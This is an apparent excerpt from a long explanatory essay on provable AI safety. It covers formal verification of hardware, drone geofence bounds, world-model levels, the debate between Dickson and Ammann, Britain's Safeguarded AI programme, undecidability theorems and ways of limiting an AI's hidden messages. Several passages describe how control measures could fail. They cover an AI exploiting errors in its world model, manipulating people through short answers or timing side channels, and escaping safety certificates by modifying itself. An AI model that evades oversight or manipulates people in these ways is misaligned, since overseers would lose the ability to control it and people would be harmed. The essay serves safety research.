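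Measurements need to cover conditions that an adversary could create, as well as normal use. Bob's detectors, for example, had worked properly with the light their makers expected. The list also needs an entry for leaks in general, because a device can pass every listed test and still have a channel nobody thought of. This is the same problem as the incomplete list of energy inflows for the warehouse robot, which monitoring can reduce but not remove.

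### Putting the physics of the chip into the proof

Omohundro's proposal to rule out rowhammer by proof depends on knowing which patterns of memory use are dangerous. He wrote in the 2024 discussion that a full solution would probably need a formal model of the memory chip, including its electromagnetic and material physics, and that this model might identify all the dangerous patterns. Software could then translate unsafe programs into equivalent safe ones.

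Chip makers already use formal proofs. A faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994, and the company then funded academic research on verification. But Omohundro pointed out that chip makers have concentrated on whether digital circuits are logically correct. Such proofs usually treat a memory cell as a perfect store of a 0 or a 1, an assumption that rowhammer violates.

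A physical model would take far more work. A 16-gigabit memory chip has about 17 billion cells, which differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect, and one weak cell could break the guarantee. The relevant details are often trade secrets and change with each generation. The most vulnerable chips that Kim and colleagues tested in 2014 needed about 139,000 activations of a neighbouring row before a bit changed, but by 2020 some newer chips needed only about 4,800. AI can reduce the work of producing the proofs, but someone still has to measure the chips.

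A sound abstraction would take less work, because the proof could use one measured number per chip model instead of a simulation of 17 billion cells. The proof could assume that no bit changes if a row's neighbours stay below that number of activations, with a generous safety margin. The hardware would count activations and refresh the threatened cells before the count got that high. An April 2024 update to the DDR5 memory standard added a way to count activations for each row.

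But a simple abstraction can leave out a physical effect that matters. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich described RowPress, a related disturbance that depends on how long a row stays open as well as how often it opens. It can change bits after far fewer activations, so a proof based only on the old count would have been wrong for those chips. A detailed physical model might have predicted RowPress if it included the right mechanism. Otherwise, its designers would have had to discover the effect by testing real chips, as the researchers did.

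## Adding a model of how the world changes

A limit on row activations is a very small model of how a memory chip changes. Guarantees about machines that move among people need larger models. Each added assumption can make the guarantee much tighter, but it is also one more thing that could be false.

### How far a drone can get in ten minutes

Suppose a 1-kilogram drone with a 100-watt-hour battery takes off from a field in still air, and people nearby want to know how far away it could be ten minutes later.

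The speed of light limits how far the drone can travel, even if we know nothing else about it. This limit is extremely reliable but too large to be useful, because light travels 1.8 × 10¹¹ metres in 600 seconds, which is more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Conservation of energy does better. The battery holds 360,000 joules. If all of that became kinetic energy, then

½ × 1 × v² = 360,000, so v ≈ 850 metres per second

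and the drone could travel about 500 kilometres. This assumes that no energy comes in from outside and that the drone keeps its full mass. If it dropped half its mass at the start, the same calculation would allow 720 kilometres.

A much tighter limit requires a dynamical model. Suppose tests show that the propellers push with at most 12 newtons, and that air resistance, in newtons, is 0.03 times the square of the speed. The drone cannot go faster than the speed at which the two are equal:

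0.03v² = 12, so v = 20 metres per second

At that speed the drone covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes. The model overestimates the speed because it assumes the drone can use all its thrust to move sideways, when most of the thrust has to hold it up. In level flight the drone would reach only about 15 metres per second, so the limit still holds.

The last step adds a geofence, a boundary on the map that the drone's controller must not let it cross. Suppose the controller always brakes once it reads a distance of 250 metres from the field. The reading may be wrong by 5 metres. The controller may take half a second to react, during which the drone could fly another 10 metres. While holding itself up, the drone can slow down by 6.9 metres per second every second, so stopping from full speed takes 29 metres. The furthest it can get is

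250 + 5 + 10 + 29 = 294 metres

| Assumption added | Furthest distance | What could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | 1.8 × 10¹¹ metres | An error in relativity |
| The battery is the only source of energy, and the drone keeps its mass | about 500 kilometres | A lift on a rocket, or dropping parts |
| Thrust and air resistance match the tests, and the air is still | 12 kilometres | Wind, new propellers, a more streamlined body, or a ride on a fast lorry |
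| The geofence controller works | about 300 metres | Fake GPS signals, altered software, a failed motor or strong wind |

The last two steps reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,700, but they rely on facts that someone has to measure and keep true. A steady wind of 10 metres per second would add 6 kilometres to the 12. In a wind above 15 metres per second, the drone could not hold its position and would drift over the fence unless it landed.

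When one assumption fails, part of the guarantee may still hold. If someone fakes the GPS signal, the fence no longer works, but the 12-kilometre limit still holds because its proof doesn't rely on GPS. Someone judging a guarantee can therefore ask, for each assumption, what would still hold if that assumption failed.

Even the tightest of these limits does not protect a person standing in the field. Doing so would require a model of where people are and how they move.

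### World model, specification and verifier

The guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues organises such assumptions into three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs change its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that model. For the drone, the world model contains the equations for thrust and air resistance, and the specification requires the drone to stay within 300 metres.

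Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could confirm, for example, that the dam's control room sends only 32-bit commands, but it could not rule out that one of them would drown someone.

The verifier doesn't have to simulate every possible flight. Write x for the drone's distance from the field, v for its outward speed and a for its braking rate, and define

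B = x + v²/2a

which is the distance at which the drone would stop if it braked now. During braking, x grows at the rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so B stays constant. Leaving aside delays and measurement errors, B is at most 250 + 29 = 279 metres when braking starts, so x can never exceed 279. This covers every flight, much as the spring's constant energy limited its position at all times. Researchers call a function like B a certificate. AI can search for one when a system is too complicated for people to find it.

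The framework also allows weaker assurances than a proof that failure never happens. A verifier might prove that the probability of failure is below a given level, or produce an estimate that becomes reliable only with more computation. In every case, the world model must cover all the future effects that matter to the specification.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

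- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the design of the AI.
- **Level 1:** The model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the models of cause and effect, which may have come from machine learning.
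- **Level 4:** A formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

The drone's 12-kilometre limit is at about Level 3, since it uses measured values that an expert could check. To reach Level 4, someone would have to derive the air resistance from the behaviour of the molecules flowing around the drone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this in layers, treating a fluid as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms and so on, though they expect the computation to be immense. The specification would also have to keep the system within the range where the laws are known to hold, which is the subject of Carroll's argument about everyday physics.

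The circle around Lyon was a sound abstraction for a single hour. A model that moves forward in steps must include every possible outcome at each step. Suppose the drone flies along a straight road in either direction, and a simplified model records once a minute only which kilometre of the road it is in. At 20 metres per second, the drone can travel 1.2 kilometres in a minute. If it starts between the 3- and 4-kilometre posts, it could end up anywhere from 1.8 to 5.2 kilometres along the road. The model must therefore list kilometres 1 to 5 as possible, numbering each kilometre by the post at its start.

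In general, let f move the exact state forward one step, let g do the same for the simplified state, and let a turn an exact state into a simplified one. The abstraction is sound if taking a real step and then simplifying never gives a result that the simplified model left out. In symbols, a(f(x)) must stay within g(a(x)) for every exact state x.

A model that listed only the neighbouring kilometres, 2 to 4, would not be sound, because a drone at 3.9 kilometres can reach 5.1. Someone could use this model to "prove" that a drone starting at the beginning of the road stays within 11 kilometres over ten steps, although it can fly 12.

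The sound model overestimates instead, because it rounds up at every step, and allows up to 21 kilometres after ten minutes. That limit is correct but loose, and a model that is too loose can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. Dividing the road into 100-metre sections lowers the limit to 12.1 kilometres but creates ten times as many states to check. The difficulty at Level 4 is therefore finding a model that leaves nothing out, is detailed enough to be useful and is still small enough to compute with.

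Few specifications can reach Level 5, even though it sounds ideal. A proof that a program never writes to its activity log can hold whatever the weather, the economy or the user does. No such proof is possible for the geofence, because in some possible world the wind blows at 100 metres per second. Most harms depend on what the world is like, so a specification that rules them out cannot hold in every world.

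Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect designers to mix levels within one system. The drone's control program might be at Level 5 and its aerodynamics at Level 3. For people and other things too complicated to predict, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to hold for all of them. For example, the model might allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second.

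### What a small error costs over many steps

A footnote in the paper shows how to allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model will stay safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each step lasts a second, a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can support only a 37 per cent guarantee for the next 17 minutes. A 99 per cent guarantee requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step for the same period, and about one in three billion for a year.

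The true odds may be much better, because a model can be wrong without anyone getting hurt. An unexpected breeze matters little when the drone is far from the fence. But someone has to estimate ε by testing, because the proof can't supply it, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those of the tests.

An adversary can make the estimate meaningless. If the model fails in one wind condition out of a thousand, an attacker who waits for that condition encounters the failure every time. Something similar can happen without an attacker if an AI searches for plans that score well in the model, since some of the best-scoring plans may exploit the model's mistakes.

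One way to limit the effect of the model's errors is to verify the system for a short period and shut it down at the end of it unless it passes again. Over ten steps, the formula gives 99 per cent. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the figure falls back to 37 per cent unless new measurements reveal the model's errors along the way.

### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

In a 2024 article, which also started the argument about freezing water, Dickson objected to both the framework and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. The most general objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the landing computer, but nobody proved that the rover would land. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software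 accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agreed that the guarantees concern a model, which is never a perfect copy of the world. But a sound abstraction can still support true conclusions, as with the drone's top speed.

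Ammann would also add protection against errors in the model. A monitor compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ too much. A related design, the "black-box simplex" architecture, doesn't require a proof that the main AI is safe. Before each command takes effect, a checker tests whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. A geofence can use this design to let the AI fly a drone freely until one more command would leave too little room to brake. Then the backup, which still relies on a correct model of braking, takes over.

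Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the squashy rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it is sound, and Ammann notes that the model has no certified error bound. A robot can misjudge one ball in fifty and still win the match, but a safety guarantee has to hold in those rare cases too.

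Dickson used the human brain to illustrate the warning about missing data on starting conditions. In 2024, researchers at Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. At that rate, a map of one whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

Ammann responds that only exact predictions need complete data. This is right for the drone, because its limit depended only on the drone starting at rest in the field. The response helps much less when harm depends on fine detail. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues conceding that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot provide.

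Complexity causes trouble in software too. A commenter on Dickson's article readily accepted that programmers could prove that a program does what they want. Proving that it will never harm anything else is far harder. A series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server on the internet. Proving that this can't happen would require a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

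Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones with proof in mind. That is a good answer for drones and control software, but it does not help with the human body, which is why participants in the debate kept returning to DNA.

### Proving that a stretch of DNA is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA synthesis among their examples. The specification would rule out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and allow useful ones. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI would verify that the risk from a sequence stays below a cautious limit.

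Dickson argued that this would require a complete simulation of a virus inside a human body over several years. One of the most advanced cell simulations at the time, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated than that one.

Another commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something narrower, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A ban on a fixed list of sequences needs no model of the body, so a proof that a synthesiser obeys it could come close to Level 5. This answers Dickson's point about computation, but such a list would not cover new pathogens, which are the main reason to worry about AI in biology. The paper's worked example also requires more than a list.

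Ammann's response proposes a test that falls between these two extremes and doesn't require simulating a whole body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a computer could pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Ten viral proteins and roughly 3,000 human surface proteins would make roughly 30,000 pairs to check. If no pair permits entry, the virus can't infect people.

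This illustrates a sound abstraction because it replaces a question that is too hard to answer with a smaller one that errs on the side of caution. But it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells to work. Ammann would therefore look for an antibody against each suspicious protein and refuse to make a fragment only if no such antibody exists.

The test would be sound only if the list of surface proteins were complete and the calculation never missed a way for a virus to enter a cell. It would also miss harms that don't depend on how viruses enter cells, such as Dickson's earlier example of someone using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human cells. Ammann acknowledges that the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities. For now, it is feasible to prove the narrow claim about a list, but not that a new sequence is harmless.

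### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework doesn't solve the safety problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Its supporters now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

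Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. They conclude that if AI is dangerous enough to worry about, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The first reply is convincing, but the second proves too little, because a guarantee has to cover every plan and an attacker needs only one that works. A burglar can know that one window is loose without a model of the whole house. The AI's own predictions may also be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can audit.

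Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves, but how much this helps depends on the new problem. For the drone, a question about what an inscrutable AI will decide becomes one about wind speed and propellers, which is real progress because an engineer can answer it with instruments. For DNA, the new question is how human cells respond to molecules they have never been exposed to, which scientists may find just as hard to answer as the original question.

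Ammann's response draws a similar line, recommending the framework where the science is solid and small disturbances do not grow out of control, as in electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann considers the framework unpromising for chatbots because language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Ammann also excludes AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, since such a system might act in ways the world model does not include.

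Recent results support the view that models and specifications are now harder to get right than proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that asks AI systems to write programs and prove them correct, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which its creators had accepted. If experts make such mistakes about short programs, they will probably make them about power stations too.

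Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with modelling the physical world, and that help with modelling would come too late. The first prediction has held up well. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases its authors had overlooked, while people audited the result. The evidence from software does not settle that disagreement, because the world model for software mostly describes a processor.

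### How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed

ARIA, the British research agency, has been trying to put the framework into practice since mid-2024, in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple directed it at first. The original plan was to build a proof-checking gatekeeper and demonstrate it on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA hoped success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

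The plan set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He added that general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the money was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have turned down every applicant.

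ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. That plan depended partly on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA decided events had ruled out. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

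Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also gave up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely, and made society's resilience to AI the new priority, starting with cybersecurity. As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

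The same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for software with machine-checked security proofs. ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and to pay a separate team to attack their work. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and assumptions about the equipment may fail in use. Its main evidence that verified software can survive such attacks is the American HACMS trials.

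The call covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of sending bits through wires. It leaves out deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers and reading secrets from a device's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

This part of the world is the easiest to model, so the new scope fits Dickson's view of where proofs work best. But it is weak evidence for that view, because ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat, and did not report that its attempts to model physical systems had failed. ARIA has also kept funding the underlying theory. According to its *Funded projects*, that research aims to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, and about a dozen theory projects were still active in September 2026.

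The cybersecurity projects have not yet produced public results. ARIA had planned to start the first ones on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the deadline for a further batch of proposals. As of November, ARIA was still promising on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful teams "in the coming months".

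## Trying to prove something about the agent's choices

An engineer can measure a drone's thrust or a spring's stiffness, but nobody can measure an AI's future decisions in the same way. Some researchers have tried to use general theorems to show that proofs about an AI's decisions are necessary, or that they are impossible. Others have looked for an answer in physics.

### What a missing proof shows

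Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which applies to first-order logic, the logic in which mathematicians usually write their axioms. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation where the axioms are true can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement has no proof, it is false in at least one situation where the axioms are true.

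That situation need not be the real one. Conservation of energy alone could not prove that the marble in the bowl would stay off the floor, so the theorem guarantees that there is a situation in which energy is conserved and the marble is on the floor. In one such situation, the marble jumps straight through the side of the bowl, which real marbles can't do. Adding the premise that objects move continuously made the proof possible without any change to the marble or the bowl, so the proof had been missing only because the axioms were too weak.

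If conservation laws are the only axioms, such situations are very common, because any harmful state with the right totals of the conserved quantities qualifies. At the dam, those laws could not rule out the command OPEN even if the transmitter could send only SHUT.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, which helps in some cases. If the axioms describe such a machine completely, listing every state and the state that follows it, then only one situation fits the axioms, so a missing proof does mean that the machine can violate the property.

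To see what this premise does, imagine a computer with unlimited memory that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and opens the dam's gate if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, as mathematicians believe, the gate will never open, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove this. A real computer would run out of memory, and a complete record of its steps up to that point would be a proof of safety. That record could be impossibly long, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

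The axioms must also describe everything the safety property mentions. A full description of the computer is enough to determine whether it sends OPEN, but not whether anyone drowns.

In practice, people will know only that a search has failed to find a proof, perhaps because the search was too short. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the proposal on the forum LessWrong, expects people to demand properties that don't exactly match their needs. If a property is stricter than necessary, the lack of a proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A drone that might fly 400 metres from its field fails a requirement to stay within 300 metres, but this hardly matters if the nearest house is 2 kilometres away.

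Omohundro made a more convincing version of the argument earlier, in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015). Omohundro accepted that an AI that learned human morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but argued that nobody could become sure enough of this to deploy it responsibly, and that a rigorously correct argument for its safety would be a proof. This claim is about what people can know, so it doesn't need the completeness theorem. Ten years later, in an online discussion, Omohundro wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". Experience with software bugs supports this as a generalisation but doesn't prove it.

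### Why no checker can judge every program

Other researchers have used logic to argue that proofs of safety are impossible, starting from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. For example, it would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

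In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extend this result to harm. They start with any program that is isolated from the world and add a final instruction that harms people, such as opening a dam's gate above swimmers. The new program does harm if and only if the original one stops. A checker that could tell whether any given program is harmful could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

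Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general theorem in 1953. It covers yes/no questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. No checker can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs.

These theorems do not show that any particular AI is impossible to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

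One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. They discussed "busy beavers", the very simple computers that write the most symbols before stopping, for a given number of internal states. No general method can identify them, but people have now done so for machines with five states. In 2016 the five-state record was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and the behaviour of about 40 other machines was still unknown. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof.

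Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw the objection that engineers need to verify only particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as input. They dismissed formal verification as too restrictive for such a machine, though useful for tasks like scheduling trains. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Such a design would exclude today's AI agents, which routinely write and run new programs.

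A better answer to Rice's theorem is that a gatekeeper can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid safety proof, even though this means rejecting many safe programs. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe. This is why Omohundro advises designing systems for verification. The drawback is that people lose whatever the rejected programs could have done for them.

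*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) shows that no safe and trusted system can be an AGI, as it defines those terms. In the paper, a safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human capability.

Suppose a variation on Turing's program asks the system whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system declines to answer, the program stops. A system that never makes a false claim has to decline, so a person who trusts the system can correctly conclude that the program stops, which the system can't do. This is a very small loss, since a system could fail such questions and still be better than people at designing bridges. The paper notes that real deployments might use less strict definitions.

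*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But an AI that is unpredictable in some respects can still be predictable in others. For example, if a timer cuts its power at midnight, we can predict that it will be computing nothing five minutes later.

### Systems built to stop

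In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that are certain to stop. They agree with Tegmark and Omohundro that engineers should assemble AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary AI afterwards.

A simple neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always stops. In principle, one could run it on every possible input and have a "judge" program decide whether each output is acceptable, but there are too many inputs to do this in practice. A 100-character message has 800 bits, so there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible messages of that length.

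Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The proof that every released output passes the judge is then very short, and it holds for any network that always stops.

An AI agent uses such a network in a loop, and the loop might never end. The simplest solution is a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that makes continuing less and less attractive:

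U = R − αe^(βt)

Here R is the reward for what the system achieves, t is the time it has been running, and α and β set how quickly the penalty grows. If R is never more than 100, α is 1 and β is 1 per hour, the penalty exceeds every possible reward after 4.6 hours. But unlike the counter, the penalty makes the system stop only if the system chooses whatever maximises U, which is the kind of claim about its decisions that needed proving.

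A system that is certain to stop can still do harm first, because sending the command OPEN takes just 32 microseconds. Melo and colleagues' constraint makes it possible in principle to determine whether a system is aligned with human values, though possibly not in any practical amount of time. They acknowledge that the constraint doesn't make the system aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this doesn't go far enough. Someone can check one finite machine by going through all its states, but a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether all possible finite machines have it. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a guarantee has to cover all of these machines because a self-modifying AI might become any of them.

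Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

This conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes a self-modification process that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, but designers can choose a process that never does. Suppose a heating controller rewrites its own program every night, and a fixed circuit between the controller and the boiler replaces any setting above 25 degrees with 25. The boiler will never receive a setting above 25, no matter how many times the controller rewrites itself. This requires that the controller be unable to alter the circuit, which is a problem of hardware design rather than logic.

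### A fault in someone else's database

The rule for the heating controller fits in one line, but for most harms, nobody knows how to write the judge. An example from the debate over Dickson's article shows why. In it, harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server.

Suppose a program can send 50 kinds of request to a database, all listed in the database's manual. There are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten requests, and one of them might trigger an unnoticed bug that makes the server lose a hospital's records. Forbidding certain requests would not prevent this, because every request in the sequence is legitimate, and a list of forbidden sequences would omit this one because nobody knows it is dangerous.

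The programmers could forbid the program to affect anything outside itself. That rule is easy to specify, but it would make the program useless. The commenter who gave the example pointed out that software is still much easier than biology, because people can know software down to the last bit.

Omohundro's strategy of protecting infrastructure suggests proving something about the database instead. In replies to McCluskey's review, he listed simple specifications that would suit almost any program, such as never writing outside its own memory and never revealing private information. If the database's owner proves that the database meets these specifications, no sequence of requests from any sender can make it violate them, so this one proof replaces a separate proof about every sender.

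That is a good solution for software that people can afford to replace, but it leaves old servers exposed until their software is replaced. It also doesn't cover every fault. A database could meet all of these specifications and still give a doctor the wrong patient's file if the doctor is allowed to see both patients' files.

Some ideas are hard to specify at all. "Dog" is one, and "harmful virus" and "terrorist" are harder to define. Another commenter on the review asked for a mathematical definition of a dog, meaning a function that takes the colours in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image and gives the probability that it contains a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network to recognise dogs and use the network as the definition, but then a proof that an AI agrees with the network is only as trustworthy as the network.

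Omohundro replied that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He expected the first rules to be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A computer could check some of these exactly, such as who may open a freezer. Others depend on trained staff to recognise a risk, and turning those into code raises the problem of the dog again.

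### Modelling human psychology

An AI that can talk to people can also do harm through them, and nobody can replace people with a verified version. Ammann, defending guaranteed safe AI, wrote that the framework was meant for systems that might be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A reader asked how anyone could produce a sound abstraction of human psychology, which would have to include every way a message could influence people.

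Another reader suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can take control of a person. The system would then have to send fewer than N bits. This fits Ammann's earlier proposal for preventing hidden messages, which requires a proof that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer is. Asked to factor 8,051, for example, the AI can answer 83 and 97 or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If an engineering problem had 1,024 acceptable solutions, the choice among them could convey 10 bits. Ammann would accept a limited amount of choice where uniqueness is too hard to prove.

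The idea is attractive because it requires counting bits instead of having a theory of the mind. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and it probably depends on the length of the period, since a thousand bits in a minute may influence someone more than a thousand bits spread over a year. Every use of the system adds to the total, so people would also have to limit how often they use it. The AI might also leak extra information through the time it takes to answer.

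The assumption is also false for some questions, whatever the value of N. If a general asks whether enemy missiles are on their way, a one-bit answer could start a war. The proof of correctness is supposed to prevent a false answer, but here it would have to establish whether the missiles are really on their way.

A defender of the framework proposed training the AI to avoid hidden messages. The training would penalise needlessly complex answers and discourage the AI from favouring one answer over another that is equally simple. The defender expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and wanted to fund an experiment to test it. Under the proposal, the AI should influence people's minds only by achieving the goals they had agreed on. A critic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, so the protection is weaker than "guaranteed" implies.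 The critic is right, because whether the training works is an empirical question about a neural network, and the framework was meant to avoid relying on such questions.

Proofs that an answer is the only correct one would work for some valuable tasks, including many in mathematics, but not for giving advice or negotiating a contract, where many answers are acceptable and the purpose is to influence someone. The reader who had asked about psychology also wanted to know what share of economically valuable work the method could cover, which is a good way to judge its importance.

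### Fagan's physics of efficient agents

If a physical law governed an agent's decisions, a proof could rely on that law without specifying harm or modeling the agent's mind. Fagan's theory, which is also the source of the causal footprint, comes closest to offering such a law. It suggests that a system that keeps processing information has a physical reason to preserve its own structure.

Fagan defines intelligence as the useful work a system does towards a goal for each nat of information it processes irreversibly. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) A system that does 100 joules of such work and irreversibly processes 50 nats scores 2 joules per nat. A second measure, which Fagan calls consciousness in a purely operational sense, divides the work by the information the system preserves internally.

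The reasoning about structure goes roughly like this:

1. A physical memory stores information by settling into one of several stable positions, like a marble in the left or right dent of a tray.
2. Merging two of these positions into one loses information, so Landauer's limit sets a minimum for the heat that the system releases. Fagan extends the limit to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum.
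3. Reversible changes that preserve the system's structure do not have this minimum cost.
4. A system that relies on such changes may therefore do the same work with less irreversible processing. If the system in the example needed only 25 nats, its score would double to 4 joules per nat.

This shows that preserving structure can be efficient, but a system won't necessarily do what is efficient unless something favours efficient systems, such as natural selection or an engineer trying to cut electricity costs. For today's computers, the pressure to preserve structure for this reason would be tiny, because Landauer's limit accounts for only a few millionths of the power they use.

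The theory doesn't predict any particular choice. In Fagan's equations, a rule gives the probability of a system's next internal state based on its present state and what crosses its boundary. The equations don't specify that rule, which contains all the system's decisions. Fagan also treats what the system sends out through its boundary as given. Two control rooms could preserve their memories equally well and use the same energy while one sends OPEN and the other sends SHUT.

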